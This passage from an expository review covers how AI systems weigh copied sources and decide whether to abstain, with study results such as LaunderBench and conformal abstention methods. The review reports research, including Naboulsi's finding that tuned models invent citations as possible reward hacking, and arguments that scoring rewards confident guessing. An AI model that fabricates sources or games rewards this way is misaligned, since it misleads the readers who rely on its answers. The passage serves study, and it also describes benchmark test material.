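| Attribute | An identifiable origin that the system cannot verify, or that has a stake | "According to the harbour board, it opened in 1874." |
| Hedge | Relayed reports whose origin is unclear, or an inference | "It may have opened in 1847. Several websites give that year without a source." |
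| Withhold | No usable evidence, or a claim that even a hedge would spread unfairly | "I found no reliable source for the opening date." |

An attribution should name the original source wherever the system can find it. When forty newspapers repeat one agency's report, "according to forty newspapers" makes it look like forty separate reports. "Widely reported" also misleads, because it describes repetition without identifying who established the fact. "Possibly" on its own warns the reader but leaves out the source they would need to judge the claim.

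The grammar of many languages includes part of this ranking. Jiao and colleagues note that speakers of these languages must mark how they know what they assert, with a separate form for reported information. English speakers can leave out how they know something, so a gate for English answers has to add that information.

### Text can claim any origin

The ladder depends on knowing where a claim came from, and text alone cannot establish this. For example, someone who has never seen the logbook could begin a web page with "Transcribed from the keeper's logbook, 1874".

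Kawada and Kellis distinguish three kinds of provenance, or information about origin. Claimed provenance is a statement in the text about its own origin. Role-based provenance is a message's position in a conversation, such as a slot reserved for a calculator's output. Authenticated provenance depends on something outside the text. If a gate gives extra trust to text labelled as a calculator's output, anyone who can write the label can get that trust for their own text.

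This limit applies however well the model reads. Let $Q_1$ be the probability distribution of texts from the real origin and $Q_0$ the distribution of texts from an impostor. If the two are equally likely beforehand, the lowest error rate that any test of the text can reach is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - \text{TV}(Q_1, Q_0)\bigr),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. An impostor who can write anything can imitate the real origin exactly. The distance is then 0, and the best test is a coin toss.

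Cryptography can restore the difference between messages from the real source and those from an impostor. The real source computes a short tag from the message and a secret key, and sends both the message and the tag. Software outside the model checks that the two match. This check has to happen outside the text because an impostor could also write "tag verified". An impostor without the key has almost no chance of producing a valid tag, so the distance is close to 1 and the error rate is close to 0.

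A valid tag still does not make a claim true. Alpay and Alpay prove this with two imagined worlds that have the same keys and the same signed message. The message is true in one world, and the signer is mistaken in the other. Software that receives only the message and its signature must respond identically in both. A signature also proves only what the signer did. If the guidebook's publisher signed its text, the signature would prove that the publisher issued the date 1847, but not that a keeper wrote it down.

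For most web pages, a gate has even less evidence. A secure connection shows which website served the page, but not where the website got its information. The page that mentions the logbook therefore supports the claim "according to this website, the logbook gives 1874". To attribute the date to the logbook itself, the system would need a copy of the logbook from someone it has reason to trust, such as the archive that holds it.

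## How models treat claims that many pages copy from one source

A gate that counts origins instead of pages has to recognise when several pages share an origin, as news articles often do. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-identical text and linked 18.9% of them to a copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because their sample held only 28% of the collection and many articles had copies outside it.

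In 52 of the 150 linked pairs sorted by cause, both outlets carried the same news-agency story. In another 40, newspapers with the same owner shared an article. Another 22 involved other syndicated material, eight reproduced a press release, and one republished another outlet's article. The remaining 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages, but removing such text hardly changed the overall share.

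### Five pages and one weak origin

LaunderBench, the test by Jiao and colleagues, has 100 main scenarios. Each is about something invented, so no model can have learned the answer in training. The model receives five pages, each of which lists the pages it cites. One scenario is about the melting point of "Karneth bronze". Four pages give 924 °C as a well-established figure, but all four cite the same hobbyist's blog. The hobbyist melts scrap in a garage, never got a clean thermometer reading and describes the figure as a hunch.

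Copied claims also come from anonymous forum guesses, unsourced wiki edits, low-quality articles written to attract search traffic, and satire that later writers took as fact. The citations form a single chain, a star in which every page cites the origin, or two chains that look separate but lead back to the same page.

Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote the scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 checked that GPT-5.5 itself had no prior knowledge of the claim, that the origin was weak and that every page led back to it. About 40% of the first drafts failed these checks. Ninety-six of the scenarios also have a matched control, in which at least two independent primary records support the same claim. For the bronze, these records include a laboratory's measurement report and a certified registry entry. The controls make it possible to identify a model that doubts everything. In another version, the origin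 is still weak, but an editor's note on one of the other pages warns that the figure is unverified.

Each model was prompted to answer the question and state how well established the answer was. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, then classified each answer as presenting the claim as established, hedging it, tracing it to a weak origin or not committing to it. Five human annotators labelled 72 of the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. The majority of annotators agreed with the judge every time on whether an answer presented the claim as established.

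The table shows the share of claims that each model labeled "established". A good model scores low in the first two columns and high in the third.

| Model | Weak origin | Weak origin with warning | Independent records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 4% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74% | 1% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 1% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 1% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 0% | 100% |
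| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 1% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 0% | 100% |
| o3 | 5% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 79% |

Seven models called 29% to 96% of the weak claims established. The other five did so for at most 5% and still accepted 79% to 100% of the controls, so general caution does not explain their success. Among the six models that failed most often, 79% of the failed answers cited agreement between several sources as the reason for confidence. The editor's note nearly eliminated the failures, which suggests that these models can act on a warning but often don't identify the problem from the pages alone.

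Claude Sonnet's caution about the controls came partly from the test design. The pages had placeholder web addresses, which Sonnet cited as a reason for doubt in 13 of the 96 controls. With a plain prompt that did not mention the strength of the evidence, it accepted 94 controls and still called none of the weak claims established.

The failure rates also depend on who writes the scenarios. Jiao and colleagues had o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write 30 more scenarios. The five commercial models with high failure rates averaged 67% on the original set, but 31% and 39% on the new ones. The five that had rarely failed did not call any of the new weak claims established. The division between the two groups is therefore better supported than any particular failure rate.

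### Citation links or the origin's wording

A careful reader of the bronze pages can notice that the blogger admits to guessing and that the other pages all cite the blog. To test the effect of the citations alone, Jiao and colleagues made 100 pairs of scenarios in which every page has the same neutral style, like an entry in a register. The two versions in a pair differ only in two citations, which determine whether the pages trace back to a single origin or to two independent ones. The table shows, for six of the models, how many claims out of 100 each called established.

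| Model | One shared origin | Two independent origins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 93 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 75 |

Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus responded strongly to the links. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted at least 98 claims in each version, and the two Qwen models accepted slightly more claims with a shared origin than with independent origins. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Jiao and colleagues tested separately, accepted 18 claims with a shared origin and 99 with independent origins.

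Haiku and Sonnet almost never failed in the main test, but here they accepted more than half of the claims with a shared origin. In the main test they had mostly been reacting to the origin's stated weakness. Wording also mattered in a further version. When the pages at the origin called the claim a personal guess, no model accepted more than 4 claims in 100, even if two independent origins gave the same answer. That may be too strict, since two people guessing independently are unlikely to arrive at the same exact figure by chance.

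Accepting a claim with one shared origin is not always a mistake in this test, because the origin is a dated register entry and not a hunch. A model that accepts both versions may be treating one register as sufficient, and Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that it may still read the links. Gemini 2.5 Flash evidently can read them. When asked directly, it correctly identified and counted the origins in 84 of the shared-origin cases and 97 of the independent ones, yet it accepted 98 claims in each version.

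### How much repetition adds

LaunderBench always uses five pages, but Metales and colleagues varied the number of reports. They showed four models one report, three identical reports from different outlets, or three differently worded reports, then asked whether the claim was true. They used 80 false claims about invented people. In some runs, they included a note telling the model that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. The table gives the share of false claims each model accepted.

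| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with note | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Two extra copies made the small models accept most of the claims, and the note did not significantly change that. Llama seems to have relied on the number of outlets, since it accepted no claims when all three copies came from the same one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64% to 76% could be chance. Different wordings did sway it, even though rewording a story adds no evidence. It also responded most strongly to the note, perhaps too strongly, because it then labeled most of the claims false, and a single source is a reason to doubt a claim but not evidence that it is false. When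 "Unsure" was also an option, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it for every claim with the note.

The models accepted true claims about invented people at almost the same rates as false ones, because the reports were their only evidence. Any rule that makes them doubt copies will therefore also make them accept fewer true claims. Prior knowledge gave some protection, but with three copies, phi4 still accepted 24% of false statements about facts that language models tend to know, compared with 7% when it saw no report.

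Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, found that the same words can carry more weight when they are simply divided into more records. They took four 40-word passages from one document on one side of a yes-or-no question, and gave them to the model either as one record of 160 words or as four separate records. They then compared the probabilities of two prepared answers, $a$, which agrees with the passages, and $b$, which does not:

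$$p = \frac{P(a)}{P(a) + P(b)}.$$

In tests of four open models (about 4 to 8 billion parameters) on two sets of questions, splitting the record raised $p$ by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging passages from four different sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. A system can therefore change how much weight a model gives a source just by dividing documents differently.

Part of this effect comes from formatting, because four records also had more headings and labels than one record did. When Liu and colleagues gave both versions the same six labelled slots and the same number of tokens, the effects shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points. All 16 comparisons still showed a positive effect, and 12 were clearly above zero.

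Their test of a disguised advertising campaign gave less consistent results. They wrote four texts in different genres, all based on one brief for an invented product, and again compared putting the texts in one record with splitting them into four. Splitting raised $p$ by 10 to 27 points in three models but lowered it by 4 in Mistral-7B. The order of the records could matter even more. In a version with four independent sources, splitting raised $p$ by 41 points for Qwen3-8B in one order and lowered it by 50 in the reverse order. An average over both orders would hide most of this effect.

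Liu and colleagues also describe two earlier studies of repetition. Naphade's *Rational synthesizers or heuristic followers?* (2026) found that paraphrases of one argument can persuade a model more than documents that give distinct support. In *Whose facts win?* (2026), Schuster, Gautam and Markert tested 13 open models that preferred some sources to others, and found that repeating a claim from a less credible source can reverse that preference. They reduced the effect by training the models and adding a prompt about credibility.

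Repetition seems to have less effect when the sources don't conflict. In a study by Ross and colleagues, models answered fictional questions from harmless documents. Duplicates and paraphrases hardly improved accuracy, but more varied documents improved it a lot. Copies may therefore change a model's answer without making it more likely to be right.

### Recognising a shared origin without using it

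A model may treat copies as confirmation even when it can identify them as copies. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to classify the sources, it marked 97 of the 100 weak cases as weak or circular. But when it was given the pages and asked to answer the questions, it called 72 of the claims established.

They then split the work into two steps, as many AI research systems do. A model read the pages and wrote a short summary, then wrote the answer from the summary without seeing the pages. GPT-4o called 76 of the 100 claims established, but only 3 when it also received its own earlier verdict on the sources. The table shows the results for four models.

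| Model | Weak cases it identified | Established, from its summary | Established, with its own verdict added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 23 | 96 | 73 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55 | 76 | 44 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 |

In the two-step version, the model can't use a doubt that its summary left out, so those failures come from lost information. But GPT-4o did almost as badly with the pages in view, so lost information can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mainly needed the verdict in a form that carried through to the answer, while the two mini models also needed a better verdict.

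More information about the links did not always help. In a smaller test with 30 weak claims, GPT-4o mini still called 22 of them established when given a full map of which page cited which. This fell to 6 with the list of origins, and to 0 with the type of source or the strength of statement the evidence permitted. GPT-4o did worse with explicit links when it had to say whether each person in a chain got the news first-hand or through someone else. It made no mistakes when shuffled sentences described the chain, but it called 29 of 60 relayed reports first-hand when given a plain list of who told whom.

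Newer models also differ in how much they use a source's track record, even when they recognise which record is better. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models 500 invented situations in which two observers disagree, for example about an item's location. Sometimes one observer had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four. When asked which had the better record, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol were always right on the main set of 300 situations, and Qwen3.8-27B was right 99.5% of the time. Swapping the two records should often change which observer a model believes. It changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 100 percentage points, GPT-5.4's by 6 and Qwen's by 0.

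The same study measured the effects of repetition and independent evidence separately. It started with one report, then repeated it, then had a second person relay the same observation, and finally gave that person an observation of their own. Each column shows the percentage-point change from the previous step in how often the model chose the answer the reports supported.

| Model | Same report repeated | Second speaker, same observation | Second speaker, separate observation |
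|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | −23 | −1 | +42 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3 | +1 | +75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +17 | +10 | +27 |
| Grok 4.3 | −3 | +7 | +35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7 | +8 | +20 |

Ideally, only the last column would be large. GPT-5.4 comes close, while Claude Opus 4.7 gave some weight to repetition. GPT-6 Sol became less likely to accept a claim when the same report appeared twice, which is hard to justify, but at least it did not treat repetition as confirmation. Its response to independent evidence also depended on the setting. In a separate part of the test that varied track records, evidence quality and independence together, independence changed its choices by less than one point, probably because track records determined nearly all of them.

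Telling a model how to weigh evidence can make its choices depend more on the evidence. In Qwen3.5-27B, swapping the observers' records changed choices by only 1 point. Restating the relevant facts just before the decision raised the effect to 26 points, and setting them out in a ledger with a rule for weighing them raised it to 64. Results were similar for Qwen3.6-27B, but the records barely affected the smaller Qwen3.5-9B's choices under any prompt.

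Models also show this gap between judging and using evidence when claims are not copied. Kawada and Kellis asked models to check proposed answers, then supplied the same answers as outside evidence in a separate trial. On logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers they had correctly rejected when checking. In medicine, *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models used to verify claims give too much credit to several reports of one clinical trial. The standard practice among medical reviewers is to link the reports of a trial and count the trial once.

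### Passing on a verdict about the sources

If a model can judge the sources but its answer doesn't reflect that judgement, a system can store the judgement and pass it to the model that writes the answer. Jiao and colleagues had Claude Opus read the pages once, write a summary and fill in a short record. The record gave the claimed value, whether anyone had verified it, the basis for the verdict, and the type of source. The type could be independent primary sources, a single unverified origin, circular reporting or unknown. GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 then wrote answers from the summary and the record, without seeing the pages.

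The four models called none of the 400 weak claims established (100 for each model) and accepted all 384 controls (96 for each). This is much better than their own answers, but Jiao and colleagues point out that the models were simply following the label, after Claude Opus had done the difficult part.

The system depends on the first model's verdict. When GPT-4.1 mini was the judge, it wrongly classed 41 of the 100 weak cases as having independent primary sources. Four models then answered each case, so 164 answers followed a wrong verdict and 236 followed a right one. The models called the claim established in 159 of the 164 and in none of the 236, so no answering model provided a useful second check on the judge.

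The record gave the same perfect results when fixed code wrote it out as an English sentence. When Claude Opus instead wrote an ordinary summary, with instructions to explain how well grounded the claim was, the answering models still called none of the weak claims established, but they accepted only 344 of the 384 controls. This was because the summaries sometimes added unnecessary caveats.

An operator has to test the judge on good sources as well as bad ones. Mistral-7B identified all 100 weak cases but recognised only 1 of the 96 controls, so a system that relied on it would cast doubt on nearly every claim. Nine of the 20 models tested as judges made no mistakes on either set, including cheaper ones such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, that test used origins whose text often reveals their weakness. Haiku also had a perfect score as a judge, but it accepted 68 of 100 claims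 with a shared origin when the pages were neutral in style. An operator should therefore test the judge on neutral pages too.

The system saves more money the more often it reuses a verdict. Claude Opus cost $12.80 per 1,000 questions when it answered directly and $11.30 when it only judged the sources. After that, a cheap model added about $0.09 per 1,000 answers. With ten answers per verdict, the total was about a tenth of the cost of ten direct answers from Claude Opus. For a question asked only once, it may be simpler to let a capable cheap model answer by itself. Working alone, GPT-5 mini called no weak claim established and accepted every control.

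The tested record also had no category for a claim that rests on one good source, such as a reliable news agency's report that forty newspapers reprint. Jiao and colleagues have since added a field for the number of independent sources. They tested only one claim at a time, so it is unclear how well the method works for a long report in which each claim has its own sources.

### Grouping copies before the model reads them

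A system can also remove the repetition before it reaches the model. Metales and colleagues grouped reports that seemed to copy one another and showed the model one report per group. To test this, they inserted claims into 15,084 real articles. Without grouping, phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims. With grouping, it accepted 9% when the claims spread through copies, 14% when a language model had reworded the articles, and 34% when the reworded articles also contained invented details. Llama 3.2 accepted 56% to 62% without grouping, and 7%, 9% and 25% in the same three cases with grouping. Grouping also reduced the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for Llama.

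Finding the copies is the hard part. Software that compared wording linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of the articles that three language models had rewritten. Metales and colleagues therefore added a check for new names, reasoning that a reporter who gathers information independently will usually mention people or places missing from the earlier article. The check separated the rewrites from independent reports of the same event almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. But it recognised only 17% of real articles that shared a source with another article. It also can't detect outlets that agree to spread the same falsehood without copying from each other.

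Keeping one report per group can discard useful details, since two articles based on the same interview may quote different parts of it. Liu and colleagues instead combine the distinct content of each group into one record and limit how much it can count. If $G$ is a group of records and $a(G)$ is the contribution of its distinct content, the total evidence is

$$E = \sum_{G} a(G), \qquad |a(G)| \le B.$$

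An exact copy adds nothing to its group, a new passage can change the group's contribution, and no group can contribute more than the fixed limit $B$. Combining passages preserved information in the experiments, where a record with all four passages from a document raised $p$ by 3 to 30 points more than a record with only one. The guarantee assumes that the groups are correct, and it covers only what enters the model. The mixed results on the advertising campaign show that models may still weigh the records in unexpected ways.

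Grouping pages that copy the same source does not show whether the original report is reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of false claims after a single report, so removing the copies would hardly help it. It would also need an assessment of the original source's reliability.

### Real incidents and missing origins

LaunderBench is easier than the web because every page shows what it cites. Jiao and colleagues also tested two sets of ten real cases in which a false or unsupported claim had spread through copying. One was the story that Alan MacMasters invented the electric toaster. Given the pages that repeated the claims, GPT-4o mini labelled 5 claims as established in the first set and 7 in the second, while Claude Opus labelled 0 and 1. Adding a page that exposed the problem reduced GPT-4o mini's counts to 0 and 1, and Claude Opus's to 0 in both sets.

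A further test on the second set added the old, unsourced Wikipedia revision in which each claim first appeared. GPT-4o mini still called seven of the ten claims established, apparently treating the origin as one more source that agreed. Claude Opus called none established, but in three cases it had already remembered from training that the claim was false when it saw only the pages repeating it. The cases are too few and the mistakes too well known to show how often copied claims on the web mislead models, but the results suggest that finding the original page won't help a model that doesn't recognise it as the source of the others.

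A research agent may not find the original page. In 120 runs with a simulated search engine, an open-source agent never retrieved the original page, a weak source, even when it was available, though the pages it did retrieve named that source in their references. All 60 final reports with GPT-4o mini called the claim established, compared with 4 of 60 with Haiku.

In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) rated 3,996 sources that 12 search systems cited from the live web. Their eight criteria included accuracy, neutrality, freshness and whether the author and owner are identifiable. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest overall score and came first on six of the eight. None of the criteria covers whether the pages cited for an answer depend on one another, so five copies of a respectable article could all score well.

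### Restricting search to professional bodies

An operator can limit the search to sources with a known standard instead of tracing every claim. *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, 2025) tested this on the live web with three models from the search company Perplexity. The 130 questions came from guidelines of the American Academy of Neurology. Half asked for facts and half described a patient. Each model answered every question four times with open search and four times with search limited to the websites of the academy and its journals. The study also included OpenEvidence, a commercial service that searches medical literature.

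Two neurologists rated the 3,640 answers as correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which system had produced them, and a third settled disagreements. The table shows the share rated correct. The last column shows the average gain, with its 95% confidence interval, on a scale where wrong answers score 0, inaccurate ones 1 and correct ones 2.

| System | Open search | Restricted search | Average gain |
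|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% | 0.23 (0.12 to 0.34) |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| OpenEvidence (own literature index) | – | 82.5% | – |

Restricting search helped Sonar, the weakest model, the most. With open search, 11.7% of its answers were wrong, and restriction cut that rate by about a third. In the two stronger models, the share of wrong answers hardly changed, so the gain came mostly from inaccurate answers becoming correct. Restriction also made the models more consistent. With open search, Sonar's four answers to the same question received different ratings for almost a third of the questions, compared with about 13% for Sonar-Pro with restricted search.

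The models' citations showed a similar pattern. When Sonar cited at least one non-professional source, such as a news site or blog, the odds of a better rating were half as high. When it cited the academy or its journals, they were 2.2 times as high. For Sonar-Pro, the odds were nearly seven times as high when it cited the academy or its journals, but did not differ significantly when it cited non-professional sources. Sonar-Reasoning-Pro's ratings did not differ significantly with either kind of source. These are correlations, and easy questions may simply lead to better sources. All three Perplexity models also did better on factual questions than on patient cases, with or without restriction, but OpenEvidence showed no significant difference.

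The main weakness is that the questions and the permitted websites came from the same organisation. Restricting the search sent the models to the publisher of the answers, which probably explains part of the gain. Masanneck argues that this can't explain all of it, because the questions were partly paraphrased, no system got everything right, and OpenEvidence did about as well with a wider range of literature. Masanneck suggests a fairer test that would keep the questions from the American guidelines but search only European ones.

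Even if the gain holds up in that test, restricting the sources improves their quality but doesn't make them independent, because ten pages on a professional body's website may all repeat one guideline.

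## Setting the threshold, and training a model to abstain

Every gate described so far produces a score, and an operator has to choose how high the score must be before an answer reaches the reader. The choice depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Developers can instead train the model itself to decline questions, which puts the threshold inside the model.

### What a wrong answer costs

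Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $k$ points. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns $p - k(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only if $p$ is above $k/(1+k)$. To place the threshold at a chosen value $t$, the operator sets $k = t/(1-t)$:

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > t.$$

A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 to a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 to a penalty of 9. If the answer 1874 for the Tarn Head lighthouse has a 60% chance of being right, a model that gives this answer earns 0.2 points on average with a penalty of 1, but loses 0.6 with a penalty of 3 and 3.0 with a penalty of 9.

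If the scoring also deducts $a$ points for an abstention, the threshold falls to $(k-a)/(1+k)$. With $k = 3$ and $a = 0.4$, the system should answer when its confidence is above 65% instead of 75%.

A gate that can also hedge has a second threshold, which the same arithmetic gives. Suppose a wrong assertion still loses 3 points, while a hedged answer earns 0.6 if right and loses 0.5 if wrong. Hedging then scores better than silence when the answer is more than 45% likely to be right, and a flat assertion scores better than hedging above 86%.

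The threshold applies to each answer separately, so it differs from the error rate that readers see. If a gate passes every answer whose probability of being correct is above 0.9, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1, only 5% of the passed answers will be wrong.

The rule also needs calibrated probabilities, which few gates produce. Semantic entropy is measured in nats and isn't a probability, and models often state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. An operator therefore needs examples with known answers to estimate how likely a claim with a given score is to be correct.

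### Why most tests reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Because a wrong answer carries no penalty, the threshold is 0, and any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Developers who tune their models to do well on these tests will therefore favour models that guess.

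Suppose two models can each reliably answer 700 of 1,000 questions. The first abstains on the other 300, and the second guesses and gets 30 of them right. The usual scoring gives the first model 700 points and the second 730, although the second has made 270 false statements. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, the first model still scores 700, but the second scores −80.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies from 1 to 10, but under the grading instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a made-up claim.

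Models have plenty of occasions to guess, because their first stage of training leaves gaps even when the text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues show this by turning a language model into a classifier, which calls a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. They prove that

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta,$$

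where $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's statements that are false and $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's error rate on an equal mix of valid and false statements. $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and $\delta$ measures a kind of miscalibration that is usually small after this stage. For birthdays, there are 364 false dates for every true one, so the middle term hardly matters. No pattern connects names with birthdays, so a model can't classify dates it has never seen. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

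They also asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's own birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their remedy is to state the threshold and the penalty in the instructions of the main existing tests, as some school examinations have done. They consider extra tests for hallucination insufficient, because a developer would still lose points on all the others. Stating the threshold matters because a cautious model and a bold one each do better under different penalties. If the instructions give $t$, one model can do best at every setting by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds $t$. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. An evaluator can check it by varying $t$ and comparing the error rates, without asking the model for a percentage. (They list the penalty at $t = 0.75$ as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

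They acknowledge that the scheme treats all errors as equally bad. A penalty based on the real harm would be better, but it would differ between applications and users, and developers would struggle to agree on it.

### Replies to the argument

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reply in *Incentives or Ontology?* that no change of incentives can eliminate hallucination. They argue that a transformer, the design behind current language models, continues patterns in text without access to the facts. In their view, it can't withhold an answer because it must always produce some token, and its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is, not whether the model knows something. They conclude that only an outside check can prevent false answers. Their own check compares claims with a structured database and forces an abstention when a claim fails. They report that it achieved perfect abstention precision.

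The argument about withholding is weak, because a model can generate "I don't know" just as it generates any other sequence of tokens. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to produce this answer, but say it has no grounds for knowing when to do so. The experiments on self-knowledge contradict the strong form of this claim but support a weaker one, since a model's internal signals predict some of its errors and miss many others. An outside database can catch some of the missed errors, but it can confirm only the facts it contains.

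OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues instead that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. A model that declines every question would never hallucinate, so this argument doesn't show how many questions a useful model would have to decline.

Direct evidence that rewards cause false answers is incomplete. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested twelve versions of open models, saved at different stages of training, on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Base models invented citations at a rate of 4.8%, which rose to 56.7% after further training. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the tuned models but not in the base ones, a difference of 48 percentage points. It also had a larger effect than asking for a longer answer, by 13 or 28 points depending on the version of the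 grading procedure.

These results fit the idea that training rewards answers that look well sourced. A simple scoring model given only surface features of the citations scored the tuned models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. But Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and it did not. The tuned models may instead follow instructions better, including an instruction to supply citations they don't have. Deciding between these explanations would require changing the reward during training and comparing the resulting models.

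Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* raises the commercial objection that a chatbot that often declines to answer would give users a worse experience. This is a reason to choose a lower threshold for casual use, where errors do little harm, but it does not show that a test should score a false answer the same as an abstention.

The proposal also depends on models following a threshold stated in the prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews several tests of this. In one, leading models refused more often as the penalty for errors grew, but still did not make the choices that would maximise their score. They chose better when the task was split into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected points. In another, RiskEval, abstention hardly changed with the stated penalty, and applying a threshold to the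 models' stated confidence afterwards gave better scores. In a third, I-CALM, models responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) helps explain this mixed record. Without a threshold in the prompt, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model it tested tended to answer when its confidence was above about 67.5% and abstain when it was below. By the cost rule, that threshold corresponds to a penalty of about two points for a wrong answer. When the prompt gave a threshold, the model abstained too often at very low confidence and answered too often above 50%. The model does use its confidence, contrary to Ackermann and Emanuilov, but an operator who needs an exact threshold should apply it outside the model.

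### Setting the threshold on labelled examples

Conformal methods choose a threshold from examples with known answers and guarantee a limit on the average error rate on new questions. They work with any score, even one that isn't a probability. Yadkori and colleagues applied them to abstention in 2024 by limiting the share of all questions that a system both answers and gets wrong.

The operator first runs the model on $n$ example questions, grades the answers and computes their scores. The threshold starts at its strictest setting, and the operator loosens it for as long as the number $W$ of answers that are both given and wrong satisfies

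$$\frac{W+1}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the limit. With 500 examples and a limit of 5%, $W + 1$ can be at most 25.05, so the gate may let through at most 24 wrong answers.

The extra 1 counts the new question as a possible error. If the new question were mixed with the 500 examples, one could find the loosest threshold that lets through at most 25 wrong answers among all 501. The threshold set from the examples alone is at least as strict, because it allows at most 24 errors and the new question can add only one. If the new question is equally likely to be any of the 501, the chance that it is one of the errors let through is at most 25/501, or 4.99%.

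A limit of this kind covers all questions, including the ones the system declines, so the error rate among the answers that readers see can be much higher. If the system answers 40% of questions, the limit allows

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{given}) = \frac{P(\text{given and wrong})}{P(\text{given})} \le \frac{0.05}{0.40} = 12.5\%.$$

In the example, 24 errors among 200 given answers would be an error rate of 12%. A gate could meet the 5% limit even if a quarter of its given answers were wrong, provided it answered only a fifth of the questions. Someone who reads "at most 5% errors" in a product description will probably expect at most one given answer in twenty to be wrong.

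*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) therefore aims to limit the share of given answers that are wrong. This is harder because that share can go up or down as the threshold loosens, since the next answer let through may be right, whereas the argument with 501 questions relies on the fact that the number of wrong answers given cannot fall.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, solve this with a confidence bound. For each candidate threshold, they count the $m$ given answers and the $F$ errors among them, then find the highest error rate $B$ that is still compatible with so few errors. One version of the bound solves

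$$\sum_{i=0}^{F} \binom{m}{i} B^i (1-B)^{m-i} = \gamma, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\delta}{K},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails and $K$ is the number of thresholds the operator tries. Dividing by $K$ is necessary because the best-looking of many thresholds may just have been lucky. The method picks the loosest threshold with $B$ no higher than the limit, or reports that the limit is unattainable.

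The table shows how much stricter this is for 500 examples (200 of them answered), a 5% limit and, for the confidence bound, $\delta = 0.05$.

| What the 5% limit covers | Wrong answers allowed among 200 given |
|---|---|
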